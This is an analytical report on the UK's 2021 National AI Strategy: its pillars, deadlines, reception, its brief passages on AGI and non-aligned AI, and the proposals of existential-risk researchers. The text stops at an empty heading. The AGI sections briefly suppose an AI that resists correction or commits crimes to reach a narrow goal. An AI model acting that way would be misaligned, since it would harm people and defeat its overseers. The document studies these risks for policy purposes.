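In a separate chapter, on governance, the government said that the programme's "emphasis on AI theory will support safety", but it did not explain how. A better theory of machine learning might help engineers predict when a medical program would fail on patients unlike those in its training data, but it could also help companies build more capable systems, whose failures might be worse. The research would reliably improve safety only if someone directed it towards that goal.

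The government gave theory less weight in its description of the programme than the word "emphasis" suggests. The first aim included the mathematics behind AI alongside low-power AI, reasoning and the way people interact with machines. The five aims refer to trustworthy AI but do not mention safety or AGI. In the strategy's press release, *New ten-year plan to make the UK a global AI superpower*, ministers presented the programme as a way to discover and develop the latest innovations.

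The strategy gave no budget for the programme and listed its launch among actions for the "next 12 months and beyond". UKRI welcomed the plan, and EPSRC's executive chair, Dame Lynn Gladden, said it was working with partners to establish the programme. The funding was supposed to become clearer after the Spending Review of October 2021. In a slide presentation, Tom Rodden, the chief scientific adviser at DCMS, promised an Action Plan that would cover "the level of investment in AI".

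In March 2022 Hall gave MPs and peers a list of what the strategy had delivered so far, and the programme was not on it. Sara El-Hanfy, head of AI at Innovate UK, did not mention the programme in her evidence either, although it was supposed to cover all of UKRI, including her agency. The Big Innovation Centre recorded that she asked for "longer term funding and visibility of that funding".

The Action Plan, published that July, did not name the programme. It repeated the strategy's £2.3 billion figure, gave sums for separate schemes and said that over the next year the government would "reinforce our academic excellence in the development and understanding of fundamental AI". This was the closest it came to the promise about theory, and it did not connect that work to safety.

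In its plan for 2022 to 2025, published that September, EPSRC (2022) said it would lead UKRI in "creating the conditions for an integrated research and innovation programme". This wording suggests that the programme was not yet running, but EPSRC had money for several of its parts. It planned up to eight AI hubs worth £80 million, twice as many fellowships for world-leading researchers, and at least £10 million a year more for the Turing Institute's national role. It also expected to put £3 million into the trustworthiness of autonomous robots after a workshop with national security partners.

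These plans are the best argument that the government kept its promise in substance. The programme was always meant to align existing schemes as well as start new ones, and researchers might not care what name appeared on their grants. But the hubs, the part closest to "AI theory", came too late. The list of science and engineering hub bids that UKRI (2023) published in May 2023 included only bids that had passed just the outline stage. EPSRC awarded the £80 million in February 2024, when the University of Bristol published *Bristol scientists supercharge Artificial Intelligence in revolutionary £80 million national initiative*.

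The reasons EPSRC gave for funding theory were also mostly about performance, though such work might make AI safer too. C2D3's *EPSRC*, a notice of the competition for hubs on the mathematical foundations of AI, said Britain needed to understand those foundations better to meet "the demands of real-world applications" and remain a global leader. Three of the nine hubs eventually worked on foundations, according to the Erlangen AI Hub's *EPSRC AI hubs*, which described their purpose as understanding AI better and making it more efficient. UKRI's *£100m boost in AI research will propel transformative innovations* said one of the hubs, led by Bristol, would study information theory for AI systems spread across many devices.

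By the end of 2022, UKRI had planned and partly funded several parts of the programme, but there is no sign that it had launched the whole programme or directed its theoretical work towards safety. UKRI later had an AI Programme led by Charlotte Deane, a senior official at EPSRC, and published its first AI strategy in 2026.

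## What did the 2021 National AI Strategy set out to do?

The research programme was one of 39 actions listed at the front of the National AI Strategy. The Office for AI published the strategy on 22 September 2021, during London Tech Week, and the DCMS secretary, Nadine Dorries, presented it to Parliament. She and Kwasi Kwarteng, the business secretary, signed the foreword. The strategy was a ten-year plan and came without new money. Most of the detail covered only the next 12 months, as the journalist Chris Middleton pointed out the day after publication.

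### Assumptions and goals

The National AI Strategy set out three "pillars" of policy, each based on an assumption about the coming decade. The first was to invest in what AI developers need, because the government assumed that progress would depend on people, data, computing power and finance, and that countries would compete for all four. The second was to spread the benefits of AI, because the government expected AI to become common in much of the economy but thought some sectors and regions would miss out unless somebody acted. The third was to govern AI, because the government assumed regulation would have to keep up with a fast-changing technology.

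Ministers described AI as a "general purpose technology" with uses in every industry, like James Watt's steam engine. If they were right, most of the benefit would come from ordinary firms using AI, so a country could invent a great deal of it and still gain little if those firms didn't adopt it. The strategy therefore devoted one of its pillars to spreading AI.

The strategy set three goals without numerical targets. Ministers wanted "significant growth" in AI discoveries made and sold in Britain. They wanted the "highest amount" of economic growth from AI, but did not say whether this meant the highest in the world or the highest Britain could achieve. They also wanted the world's "most trusted and pro-innovation" system for governing AI, though those two qualities can conflict. For example, a compulsory test for medical software might increase patients' trust in it but delay its launch.

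### What developers need

The strategy's first pillar was about supply, including the supply of skilled workers. Employers had trouble filling 69 per cent of AI and data science vacancies, according to research the government cited. Training new specialists takes years, so ministers also turned to immigration. A new "High Potential Individual" visa would admit graduates of top universities abroad without a job offer. Another visa would let a company recruit skilled workers from overseas if the company's revenue or staff numbers had grown by more than 20 per cent a year over three years.

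The Office for AI and UKRI were to review how much computing power the country needed, including the environmental impact. Training a large AI system can take a huge number of calculations on expensive hardware, and the government saw a growing gap between the computing power available to big companies and to academic researchers. Ministers claimed in the strategy's executive summary that the UK was already "a global superpower in AI", but an earlier government report had suggested that its large-scale computing lagged behind that of the United States, China, Japan and Germany.

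British firms that made or adopted AI raised £1.78 billion in 2020, more than three times as much as French firms and more than four times as much as German ones. The AI Council thought funding was short at a later stage, when a company with a working product needed much larger sums to expand and might have to sell itself to a foreign buyer. The government promised to study whether this gap existed.

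### Getting AI into use

Ministers admitted that the UK had been better at developing new technologies than at turning them into products. A study for DCMS found that 27 per cent of organisations had adopted AI, 38 per cent were planning or piloting it, and 33 per cent had no plans to adopt it. Large organisations were much more likely than small ones to have adopted it.

The main remedy was a joint programme by the Office for AI and UKRI for sectors where AI could be useful but was still rare. For example, farmers might lose crops to a disease that software could spot in photographs, but a developer may not know that the problem exists, and the farmers may not know whom to ask. The programme was meant to bring the two together, then help the developer start a company and find investors.

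The government also wanted to create demand for AI by buying it, especially for the NHS and the armed forces. It gave the example of a Ministry of Defence trial of software that adjusts electricity use in real time. Early tests suggested savings of at least 25 per cent, or about £51 million a year. The supplier was an American start-up, so the trial showed how AI could save public money but not how government purchases would help British firms.

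The pillar's title refers to benefits for "all sectors and regions", but none of its ten actions in the summary mentions a specific part of the UK. techUK's *UK National AI Strategy launched today* (2021) described the joint programme as a way to develop AI outside London and the South East. In the strategy itself, the government defined the programme by sector and did not say where in the UK the money would go.

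### Rules for AI

Under the third pillar, the government reconsidered whether Britain needed a general law on AI. In 2018 it had agreed with the House of Lords that no such law was needed, because existing regulators understood their own sectors best. The government still saw good reasons for this view. It is often hard to say which part of a system counts as AI, and a regulator that already supervises banks can act on a faulty lending program sooner than Parliament can pass a law for every industry.

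But the approach had also caused problems. The lending program might fall under the financial, data protection and equality regulators at once, and they could give the bank conflicting instructions or each assume another was dealing with it. Ministers set out three main options: remove rules that held back innovation, keep the existing system, or add principles for AI that would apply across all sectors. They left the choice to a white paper.

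According to techUK, the digital minister, Chris Philp, had already said that the government would keep "regulatory intervention to a minimum" and use existing structures where possible.

Two other actions, the CDEI's roadmap on AI assurance and a pilot AI Standards Hub, were supposed to build trust without new laws. The hub would coordinate British work on technical standards, which are mostly voluntary descriptions of good practice that industry experts agree on. A standard might specify how to measure a face-recognition program's error rate. If several countries accepted it, a company could test its product once and sell it in all of them. This pillar also includes one sentence on the risk of AGI, which the government discussed at more length in a chapter before the three pillars.

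### The timetable

The government sorted the 39 actions by pillar and by deadline.

| Deadline | Investing | Spreading | Governing | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next 3 months | 3 | 3 | 4 | Publish a defence AI strategy; consult on copyright and patents; publish the assurance roadmap |
| Next 6 months | 7 | 4 | 4 | Introduce the new visas; review computing needs; publish the white paper; pilot the Standards Hub |
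| Next 12 months and beyond | 7 | 3 | 4 | Launch the research programme; review semiconductor supply; update ethics guidance for the public sector |

Not every deadline was firm. The study of private funding is in the six-month group, but elsewhere in the strategy the government promised to report on it in autumn 2022, a year after publication. Actions in the last group had no end date.

Ministers left several of the most important decisions to later documents. The white paper on regulation was due in early 2022. A plan for carrying out the first stage would follow "later this year", according to the strategy's introduction, or "in the near future", according to its last chapter. When Dorries announced the strategy to MPs, she promised an "execution and monitoring plan" but gave no date (UK Parliament, *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, 2021). The government also promised to publish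 quantitative indicators at regular intervals to "hold ourselves to account", but until they appeared, nobody could measure progress towards the three goals.

### No new money

The government had already spent or announced all the money it listed as its own investment in AI. The £2.3 billion covered the years since 2014. A £375 million fund for innovative companies had opened in July and was not only for AI. Ministers attached no budget to the research programme, the joint programme with UKRI or the Standards Hub.

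The government had a practical excuse for publishing the National AI Strategy without a budget, because funding had to wait for the Spending Review on 27 October. It could have waited five weeks and published the two together, but it chose to launch the strategy during London Tech Week.

### Earlier plans

The strategy also drew heavily on policies the government had already announced. The visas came from the Innovation Strategy of July 2021, which named AI as one of seven families of technology in which Britain needed to stay ahead. The Innovation Strategy also introduced "Innovation Missions", which would direct research at large problems, and the AI strategy raised the question of how AI could contribute to them.

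Much of the AI Strategy's work on data came from the National Data Strategy of September 2020. Its first "mission" was to make data more available across the economy, and in the AI Strategy the government promised a framework setting out its own part in this. The work on a transparency standard for algorithms also carried out a commitment from the National Data Strategy.

The Integrated Review of March 2021, which covered defence, security and foreign policy, asked officials to decide whether Britain should "own" each important technology by leading its development, "collaborate" on it with allies, or secure "access" to what others made. The Office for AI would spend the next six to twelve months working out with other departments where AI could do most for the government's goals, partly by using this framework. Ministers had already called AI vital to national security, but they had not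 yet decided which parts of it the country most needed to control.

### How people received it

Business groups liked the strategy's ambition and asked how it would be funded. The CBI (2021), which represents employers, called it a "crucial step" and wanted the Spending Review to "match rhetoric with action". Marc Warner, the AI Council member who ran Faculty, thought the strategy was unusually good but that its main weakness was the lack of any spending figures. All Global News' *UK AI Strategy* (2021), a reworded version of his interview with the technology site TechCrunch, reports that he wanted Britain to at least match other countries, whose commitments ranged from hundreds of millions to a few billion dollars. Warner had a business interest in such spending, but people with less to gain made the same point.

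According to Global Government Forum's *UK makes bid to become global AI superpower* (2021), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, co-director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, praised the government for taking a long view. He said it must now fund its promises on safety research, horizon scanning and computing power for academics. Adrian Hilton, who directed a centre for machine vision at the University of Surrey, wanted investment in AI that served "the needs of individuals and communities".

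Opinion was more divided on regulation. techUK called rules for a single technology "undesirable and impractical" but was willing to discuss principles that applied across sectors. Warner also preferred rules that depended on how the technology was used, with stricter ones for medical diagnosis than for online shopping.

Professional bodies were more concerned with the public. Before the strategy came out, BCS, the professional body for computing, had asked ministers to give public trust "top billing". The strategy's third goal included trust, but most of the strategy was about growth. A panel of the Chartered Institute of Public Relations welcomed the plans on privacy, bias and transparency but saw little recognition of how AI would affect jobs, education and society, according to Ethical Marketing News' *CIPR’s AIinPR Panel welcomes UK government’s National AI Strategy*.

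TechCrunch was less impressed, calling it "debatable" whether the plan yet had much policy substance, in a report quoted on CompTIA's online forum.

### Signal or strategy?

In *Innovation and opportunity*, Kazim, Almeida and colleagues (2021) read the strategy as mainly a "signalling" document, in which the government told other countries and investors about its economic and geopolitical plans. They thought it was a starting point for governing AI but not a roadmap, because it left open who would be legally liable when AI caused harm and how the government would consult people on new rules.

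Kazim and colleagues were most concerned by the signal about data protection. The government was consulting on changes to the privacy law it had inherited from the European Union, and they expected a looser regime. They saw a chance for Britain to offer a system that people trusted as much as the EU's and that gave innovators more freedom. But there was a risk of isolation. A British company with European customers would still have to follow EU rules, so looser rules at home might not help it much. The EU could also stop treating British protections as adequate, which would make it harder to move personal data between the two.

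Ministers wrote in the foreword that the strategy would "signal to the world our intention" to regulate lightly. The timetable is the best evidence that it was more than a signal. Of the 39 actions, 25 had a deadline of six months or less, and MPs or journalists could check whether most of them had happened. The government would have had little reason to give its critics such a list if it only wanted to impress investors.

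The content of those actions is better evidence for Kazim and colleagues' view. Nine of the ten actions due within three months were documents, consultations or policy positions. The exception was support for short courses in digital skills, which the Department for Education was already running. About half of the six-month actions were also studies, papers or things to "consider". The rest were more practical, but the most concrete of them, the new visas, came from the Innovation Strategy.

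The strategy gave civil servants a detailed programme of work, but it gave everyone else much less to act on. A medical AI founder could have learned from it which visas her future staff might use, but she would have had to wait for the white paper to find out what rules her product would face, and for the Spending Review to find out whether there was any money to help her build it.

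## What exactly did the strategy say about AGI?

The government discussed AGI in two passages of the strategy and made related promises in two lists of actions. The first passage, "The longer term", is in a chapter before the three pillars. The second, "AI risk, safety, and long-term development", is the last part of the pillar on governing AI. One list is the summary of 39 key actions near the front, and the other is at the end of that pillar.

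The two passages and the four relevant items in the lists total about 710 words, or roughly 3 per cent of the text. Much of that is about AI in general or about dangers that already existed. Only five sentences mention AGI by name, and they make up less than 1 per cent of the strategy.

### What the government acknowledged

"The longer term" opens with the UK government warning about predictions, recalling that excitement about AI had repeatedly given way to "AI winters", periods when funding and interest dried up because the promised results were always "about 20 years away". The government still did not think officials could ignore AGI. It acknowledged that the idea might seem like science fiction, but said concern about AI safety and "non-human-aligned" systems was "by no means restricted to the fringes of the field".

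In this passage, ministers accepted that AGI was possible and that it would change "almost every aspect of life". They went further in the governance pillar, where they said they took the risk of non-aligned AGI seriously. By writing "non-aligned", they accepted that the system's own goals might be a problem, as well as misuse by criminals or hostile states. They also mentioned the risks of "unsafe future versions of the technology itself".

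The National AI Strategy did not define AGI, estimate how likely it was or suggest when it might arrive. It mentioned "extreme risks" but not human extinction, and the word "existential" appears in its passages on AGI only in the title of an article cited in the notes.

The government said AI could change the world "long before any system 'wakes up'". This phrase was misleading because it suggested that the danger from AGI would begin when a machine became conscious. A system with a badly specified goal could resist correction without being conscious.

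### Where the notes lead

The 2016 MIT Technology Review article in the notes, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* by Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell, makes the same point about consciousness. Dafoe was a political scientist at Yale whom Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) described as a research associate. Russell is the Berkeley computer scientist whom the AI Council had thanked in its Roadmap.

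Dafoe and Russell were replying to Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher who had argued that few experts saw superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, as a threat to humanity. Etzioni had asked researchers when they expected it, and 67.5 per cent chose "more than 25 years". He considered that too far ahead to foresee and inferred that these researchers weren't worried. Dafoe and Russell pointed out that Russell himself had given that answer and was worried. They argued that a distant danger can still need attention, as with climate change.

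Dafoe and Russell preferred a survey by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had asked the 100 most cited AI researchers what human-level AI would mean for humanity. More than half of those who replied saw at least a 15 per cent chance that the effect would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". This is decent support for the government's claim about the fringes of the field, although "on balance bad" covers outcomes far short of catastrophe, and Dafoe and Russell did not say in the article how many researchers replied. Etzioni apologised for quoting an insult to Bostrom but still disagreed with Dafoe and Russell on many of the details.

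Dafoe and Russell's article also explains the risk better than the strategy does. They wrote that it comes from "an optimization process more intelligent than the humans who specified its objectives", whose effects people might be unable to undo.

The government's next note cites Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Russell thus wrote or co-wrote both works cited on how widespread the concern was, which is a narrow basis for a claim about a whole field.

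The third note, on the words "peaceful, human-aligned direction", is harder to explain. It cites *Pioneering a New National Security*, a paper that GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, published on 25 February 2021, according to Northumbria University's *Cited in GCHQ report 'Pioneering a New National Security'*.

The paper is mostly about GCHQ's own use of AI, including how to avoid bias, protect privacy and keep analysts in charge of decisions about individuals. Its closest reference to alignment is a warning that a system with an unacceptable goal "may well learn how to achieve it". But GCHQ was worried about software making prejudiced assumptions about a target's ethnicity or gender rather than escaping human control.

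GCHQ called computers with "general intelligence" "firmly the stuff of science fiction" for now, and did not expect engineers to build machines that could truly replace people in the foreseeable future. The two documents do not strictly contradict each other, because ministers could agree with GCHQ and still want to prepare. But the security agency seemed less concerned about AGI than the ministers who cited it in a note. The strategy's notes show what kind of reading informed the passage on AGI, but not who wrote the passage.

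### Watching and directing

The government's "first focus" was on the economic and social effects of existing AI systems, and both passages returned to the present soon after mentioning AGI. The government's examples included deepfakes, misinformation from authoritarian states and attacks on critical infrastructure. The strategy gave officials no indication of when to turn from these problems to AGI.

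The government took "the firm stance" that it was critical to watch how AI developed, to take AGI seriously and to "actively direct the technology" towards peaceful, human-aligned uses. It stopped just short of promising to direct the technology, which would have been its boldest commitment. Directing AI would take more than the few well-informed officials needed to watch it. The government would have to get companies to build some systems and not others, through grants, rules or conditions on access to computing power.

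The government mentioned only one legal power in these passages, the National Security and Investment Act, which lets ministers block takeovers and other investments. It planned to use the Act against "a small number of potentially concerning actors". This wording seems to fit hostile buyers better than a well-meaning laboratory that had lost control of its AI system.

### Seven commitments

The government made seven commitments relevant to long-term risk, not counting statements of belief and priority. It did not say how to judge whether any of them had been met, so the last column lists evidence an MP could reasonably have asked for.

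| No. | Commitment | Who was responsible | Deadline | Evidence that it had happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Set up horizon scanning to make the government more aware of AI safety | Nobody named | Six months, or six to twelve | A team with a remit and a start date |
| 2 | Coordinate work across government to assess long-term AI safety and risks | Office for AI | None | A written assessment, with a review of the government's technical expertise |
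| 3 | Work with national security, defence and leading researchers on catastrophic risks | Nobody named to lead | "Next 12 months and beyond" | The researchers' names and a summary of what they concluded |
| 4 | Monitor progress in AI more precisely and promptly | "The government" | None | Regular reports on what AI systems could do |
| 5 | Consider narrow and more general AI as a top-level security issue | Central government, with national security bodies | None | AI's place in official security priorities, some of which might be secret |
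| 6 | Review the approach to emerging technologies in a National Resilience Strategy | Nobody named | None in the passage | A section on AI in that document |
| 7 | Support safety through research on AI theory | UKRI's planned research programme | "Next 12 months and beyond" for the launch | Grants with safety as a stated aim |

The table omits the promises to use the National Security and Investment Act and to publish how the Ministry of Defence would develop and use AI, because both were mainly about present-day security.

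Of the strategy's commitments on AGI, only horizon scanning had a fixed deadline, and ministers made nobody responsible for it. The Office for AI was responsible for the assessment but had no deadline. The government made a clearer commitment in the same pillar, where it said that the CDEI would publish a roadmap on AI assurance within three months, so anyone could check whether the CDEI had done it.

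The commitment to assess long-term risk was also odd. The government promised to do this "accurately", just after calling the changes that AGI would bring "unforeseeable". Its examples of the work were evaluating technical expertise in government and the value of research infrastructure. Both were feasible and would be useful preparation, but the government could complete them without forming a view on whether AGI was dangerous.

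The commitment to horizon scanning left even more room for interpretation. The government promised "functions" without specifying a team or a report, so one official reading AI journals part-time might have been enough to meet it. The functions were meant to increase awareness of "AI safety", which in the strategy could also mean the safety of present-day products such as medical software.

### Two lists that do not match

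The summary of key actions includes horizon scanning but omits the Office for AI's assessment, while the list at the end of the governance pillar does the reverse. Commitments 4 and 5 appear only in the main text.

Officials may have thought of horizon scanning, risk assessment and monitoring progress as one job, since the same small team could do all three, but they didn't say so in these passages. The summary omits the one task that the government gave to the Office for AI, and the governance list omits the one fixed deadline.

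That deadline differed between versions of the strategy. The PDF, marked "Version 1.2", lists horizon scanning among the actions for the "next 6 months", which ran to March 2022. The web version puts the same group of actions under "next 6-12 months", which ran to September 2022.

The action on catastrophic risks appears in both lists, with the same partners but different aims. In the summary, the government wanted to understand what the public sector could do to "safely advance AI and mitigate catastrophic risks", while in the governance list it wanted to understand how to "anticipate and prevent" them.

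The summary's wording combines two aims that can conflict, advancing AI and mitigating catastrophe. Suppose a publicly funded supercomputer would help university researchers study safety but also help them build more powerful systems. Under the summary's wording, officials could support it for advancing AI and hope to manage the dangers. Under the other wording, they would first have to ask whether it made a catastrophe more likely. "Prevent" is also more demanding than "mitigate", because people can mitigate a disaster they failed to stop. Ministers did not say which version they would follow. In both, they promised only to "understand", and neither version required the catastrophe to involve AGI, so work on cyberattacks could have met the commitment.

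These differences look more like careless editing than an attempt to avoid scrutiny, since the lists also differ on subjects unrelated to long-term risk. But they made scrutiny harder, and the wider arrangements for checking progress did not make up for it. The Office for AI was responsible for both delivering the strategy and monitoring progress, so it would judge its own risk assessment. The government also expected the AI Council to help hold it to account, but the Council could only advise.

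The promised numerical indicators were unlikely to help much here, because it is hard to put a useful number on the government's awareness of AI safety, as officials can with visas or doctoral students. The UK government was still "developing appropriate metrics" for the whole strategy when it published its Action Plan on 18 July 2022.

### Commitment or acknowledgement?

These passages can be read as a real policy commitment. Ministers had little obvious reason to bring up AGI in a plan for growth, and their mention of science fiction showed that they knew how it might sound. They raised the risk of non-aligned AGI in a command paper, which made it part of the government's stated position. They also put two actions on AI safety and catastrophic risk in the summary, the part that officials in other departments were most likely to read.

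Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who wanted ministers to fund the promises, and Toby Ord, a philosopher at FHI, called them "important commitments" in a joint statement. They said the government was "taking a leadership position" by accepting its responsibility for long-term risks. They were hardly neutral, since their institutes studied these risks and they offered to help with the work.

The passages can also be read as an acknowledgement that committed ministers to very little. The main verbs are "coordinate", "assess", "monitor", "consider" and "understand", and a department can do all of those without changing any other policy. Ministers attached no money, new staff or new powers to the work. They did not mention AGI in the foreword they signed, and the launch press release mentions neither AGI nor catastrophic risk. None of the 15 people quoted in the release, including the digital minister and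 Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, mentioned long-term risk. AGI was not one of the government's main messages, although this also suggests that ministers had not included it for publicity.

The wording best supports a reading between these. Ministers committed to learning more about the risk, but not to reducing it. That was a defensible place to start in 2021, when the government did not know whether it had enough people who understood the technology. It was also the least demanding option, and ministers did not say what they would do if the assessment was alarming.

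## What did existential-risk researchers and campaigners ask the government to do?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Toby Ord, who welcomed the strategy's passages on AGI, belonged to a small network that had been pressing the government to prepare for extreme risks. In June 2021, three months before the strategy came out, Ord and two people who had worked in government published eight proposals on AI. They asked the government to track progress in AI, hire people who understood it and fund alignment research. The network had good access to Parliament and some access to ministers and officials, but most of what is known about how it used that access comes from its own members.

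### Four organisations

The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Lord Rees and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge in 2012. Its researchers study threats that could cause human extinction or the collapse of civilisation, including AI, biological weapons and environmental damage.

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford had groups working on biosecurity and on AI governance. Ord, a senior research fellow there, had also advised the Prime Minister's Office, the Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, *Future Proof*, 2021).

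The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank, turned this kind of research into proposals for ministers. Its chief executive, Angus Mercer, had been a policy adviser in the international development secretary's office, and its director, Sophie Dannreuther, had been a strategy consultant in the Cabinet Office. Both were also research affiliates at CSER.

The All-Party Parliamentary Group (APPG) for Future Generations worked inside Parliament. An APPG brings together MPs and peers who share an interest, and Parliament recognises it but gives it no powers or money. Cambridge students created this one in October 2017. CSER (2018) reported that it had 18 members, including Rees, when it launched the following January. *Existential Risk*, the University of Cambridge's case study for the 2021 national assessment of university research, credited CSER's researchers with creating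 the group. Both accounts are partly right, because the idea came from a paper co-written by Natalie Jones, a Cambridge doctoral student and CSER affiliate.

Sam Hilton and Caroline Baylon, two more CSER affiliates, began running the APPG for Future Generations in March 2019. It had 23 members then and 108 by June 2021. The group put its costs at about £38,000 for the 15 months to May 2020. *APPG for Future Generations Impact Report 2020 − 2021* (Brian and Hilton, 2021) reports costs of £63,500 for the next 13 months, which paid for fewer than two full-time staff.

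Four charitable funders paid for the group's work over these years: the Centre for Effective Altruism, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to work out where money and effort will do the most good, and some of them consider preventing human extinction a high priority. *Future Proof* does not name CLTR's funders.

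### Lessons from nuclear safety

In 2019 Hilton wrote private notes on what a government could do about "transformative AI", meaning AI that could rapidly and radically change human welfare or power. He posted them in December 2022 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, under the name weeatquince, as *Concrete actionable policies relevant to AI safety (written 2019)*. The post came too late to influence the strategy, but Hilton was advising civil servants in 2019 and 2020 and could have used the ideas in conversation.

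His notes, *A policy professional's perspective on preventing TAI risks*, drew seven principles for AI from the rules that keep British nuclear power stations safe. Under these principles, the government should recognise the risk, make somebody responsible for it and fund research. It should also record accidents, regulate developers, build in several layers of protection and guard the technology against theft.

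Hilton thought AI laboratories could share information when a system behaved unexpectedly. Nuclear operators do this with faults, so engineers at one plant can learn from a problem at another.

He also wanted a regulator like the Office for Nuclear Regulation, staffed by leading experts and independent of ministers. It would set goals instead of detailed rules. A driverless car company, for example, would have to show that its cars were safe but could choose how to show it. Inspectors would sample a company's projects, and its record on small lapses would help them judge how it might handle something much more dangerous.

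Hilton's first principle was recognition, but he doubted that it would "currently be sensible" for a government to recognise the danger from transformative AI, because experts disagreed about it. He urged academics to build a consensus first and left government recognition for "further down the line".

By 2022 he no longer thought governments needed to recognise existential risk from AI explicitly, as long as the rules they wrote for present-day systems would still work if extreme risks appeared. He had also become wary of public funding for AI research, because it might make AI more capable as well as safer, but he was still "very very keen" on regulation.

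Hilton's notes contain at least one important error. He counted £93 million of government money as funding for "safer AI", but it was for the Sector Deal's robotics programme, so the government was spending less on AI safety than he thought.

### Three lines of defence

In *Proposal for a New ‘Three Lines of Defence’ Approach to UK Risk*, Ord (2021) proposed that the government manage extreme risks the way many companies manage theirs. In these companies, the managers of each business unit deal with its risks, a separate risk team checks their work, and independent auditors check both.

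Three officials in BEIS would form a unit with day-to-day responsibility for the risk from AI, and seven more units elsewhere in government would cover subjects such as biological threats and the electricity grid. A Chief Risk Officer, with a small office near the centre of government, would have the power to assign the AI risk to a minister and hold that minister to account for it. A National Extreme Risks Institute outside government, with its own AI expert, would examine the plans independently and recommend changes.

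Ord thought the existing system failed because nobody had to make sure that departments' plans were good enough. The latest public register of national risks had suggested that a new infectious disease might cause up to 100 deaths, and the government's plan for pandemic flu had not included a lockdown. Officials had added volcanic ash to the national risk assessment only in 2012, after eruptions in Iceland in 2010 and 2011, although they should have known of the risk from records from the 1700s.

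Hilton and Baylon had supplied part of this evidence in a paper on risk management. According to the APPG for Future Generations, they held most of their meetings for the paper in 2019, before the pandemic.

The arrangement would cost £8.26 million a year. About half would pay for the new bodies and half for their first projects, with AI getting £2.19 million of the £4.14 million for projects. AI's share fitted Ord's estimates in his book *The Precipice*, which put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about one in ten from unaligned AI, one in 30 from engineered pandemics and one in 1,000 from nuclear war.

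These were one philosopher's rough estimates, and an official who thought the figure for AI was far too high might have divided the money differently. But the argument for a Chief Risk Officer didn't depend on them, because Covid-19 had already shown that departments could prepare carefully for one disaster and then face a different one.

### *Future Proof*

Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther included the three lines of defence in *Future Proof*, which was mainly about biosecurity and AI. They chose these two risks because they thought policymakers paid less attention to them than to climate change or nuclear weapons. They rated the government's focus on AI "amber", meaning it had some policy but not enough.

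Jess Whittlestone of CSER, Markus Anderljung of FHI and Jade Leung, a policy adviser at the AI company OpenAI, contributed to the AI chapter. They divided the risks from existing technology into misuse (such as fake videos made for political ends), accidents, and damage to the structure of society (such as mass unemployment or a few companies gaining enormous power). They wrote that a human-level AI not aligned with human values would also be an extreme risk.

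They supported this with an unidentified survey of hundreds of scientists, whose median estimate for when AI would reach human level was 2040. The science writer Tom Chivers (2021), in a sympathetic article for the website UnHerd, cited surveys from 2014 and 2016 in which the median researcher gave an even chance of human-level AI by 2050. He warned that only about a third of the researchers surveyed had replied, and that they might not have been typical.

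The table gives all the recommendations specifically about AI. The last three come from the chapters on research and risk management.

| Recommendation | Cost per year | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast and track progress in AI | £600,000 | Without this, the government will fall behind and react too late |
| Bring technical experts into government | £1.5 million | AI will affect more and more of government's work, and expertise is "sorely lacking" |
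| Keep AI out of nuclear command, control and communications, and persuade other countries to do the same | No figure | It makes an accidental launch more likely, without enough benefit to justify the risk |
| Stress-test computer and AI systems throughout their lives | £200,000 | Testers need an incentive to report flaws, so that the government finds them before an enemy does |
| Change the Ministry of Defence's definition of lethal autonomous weapons | No figure | The definition differs from other governments', which makes talks harder |
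| Offer free computing power for socially beneficial uses of AI and for research on safety, security and alignment | About £35 million | Universities and charities cannot afford the computing that much leading research needs |
| Spend more on AI safety research | No figure | Unsafe systems are dangerous, and countries and companies will want to buy safe ones |
| Set up a Defence Software Safety Authority | £5 million | Badly governed military AI could hurt soldiers or civilians, or escalate a conflict by accident |

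The tracking team could be a new body inside the CDEI or the Turing Institute, or an expansion of the CDEI's existing work. If a new program could write convincing essays, for example, a team that tested each new system might warn the education department before the next round of coursework, instead of leaving it to find out from teachers.

To get experts into government, Ord and colleagues suggested copying TechCongress, a scheme that places technologists in the US Congress. They also wanted specialist posts in departments such as the Home Office and the Ministry of Defence, and a fund to help pay the salaries. They thought the government should pay for some civil servants to study AI, as the Treasury already did for economics.

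They asked the Ministry of Defence to work out how Britain could credibly promise to keep AI out of its nuclear command systems, and then to make that promise. They also wanted Britain to rule out cyber operations, including spying, against the nuclear command systems of countries that had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They did not explain why, but a government that discovered its warning system had been hacked might well fear that an attack was coming.

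The argument about autonomous weapons concerned the definition of "autonomous". The ministry applied the term only to systems that could understand "higher-level intent and direction", an ability Ord and colleagues considered close to human-level intelligence. No weapon in existence or development would qualify. A drone that selected and attacked targets by itself might therefore fall outside the British definition, while other governments were negotiating over that kind of machine.

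The proposals on research came closest to the problem of AGI. Ord and colleagues wanted the government to fund four kinds of work:

- alignment;
- robustness, so that they still work in situations unlike those in their training data;
- interpretability, or understanding what happens inside them;
- assurance, which needs new methods because the traditional ones typically don't work on neural networks.

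In his earlier paper, Ord gave the example of an AI system that might commit crimes because its only goal was to maximise the money in a bank account. The research funding could go through the Turing Institute, ARIA or the Southampton hub for autonomous systems, where alignment would have been a new subject.

Computing power was by far the most expensive of the eight proposals, accounting for £35 million of a total of at least £42 million a year. It was also the proposal most open to the doubt that Hilton later expressed about public research money. Ord and colleagues limited the offer to research on safety and "socially beneficial" applications, but the second category was broad enough to include much ordinary AI development. They separately advised caution about AI research that others could misuse.

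Existential-risk researchers and campaigners wanted the government to include extreme risks in its "upcoming AI strategy". They made eight proposals for staff, money and rules, but in none of them did they ask ministers to say publicly that they took AGI seriously.

### How they sought influence

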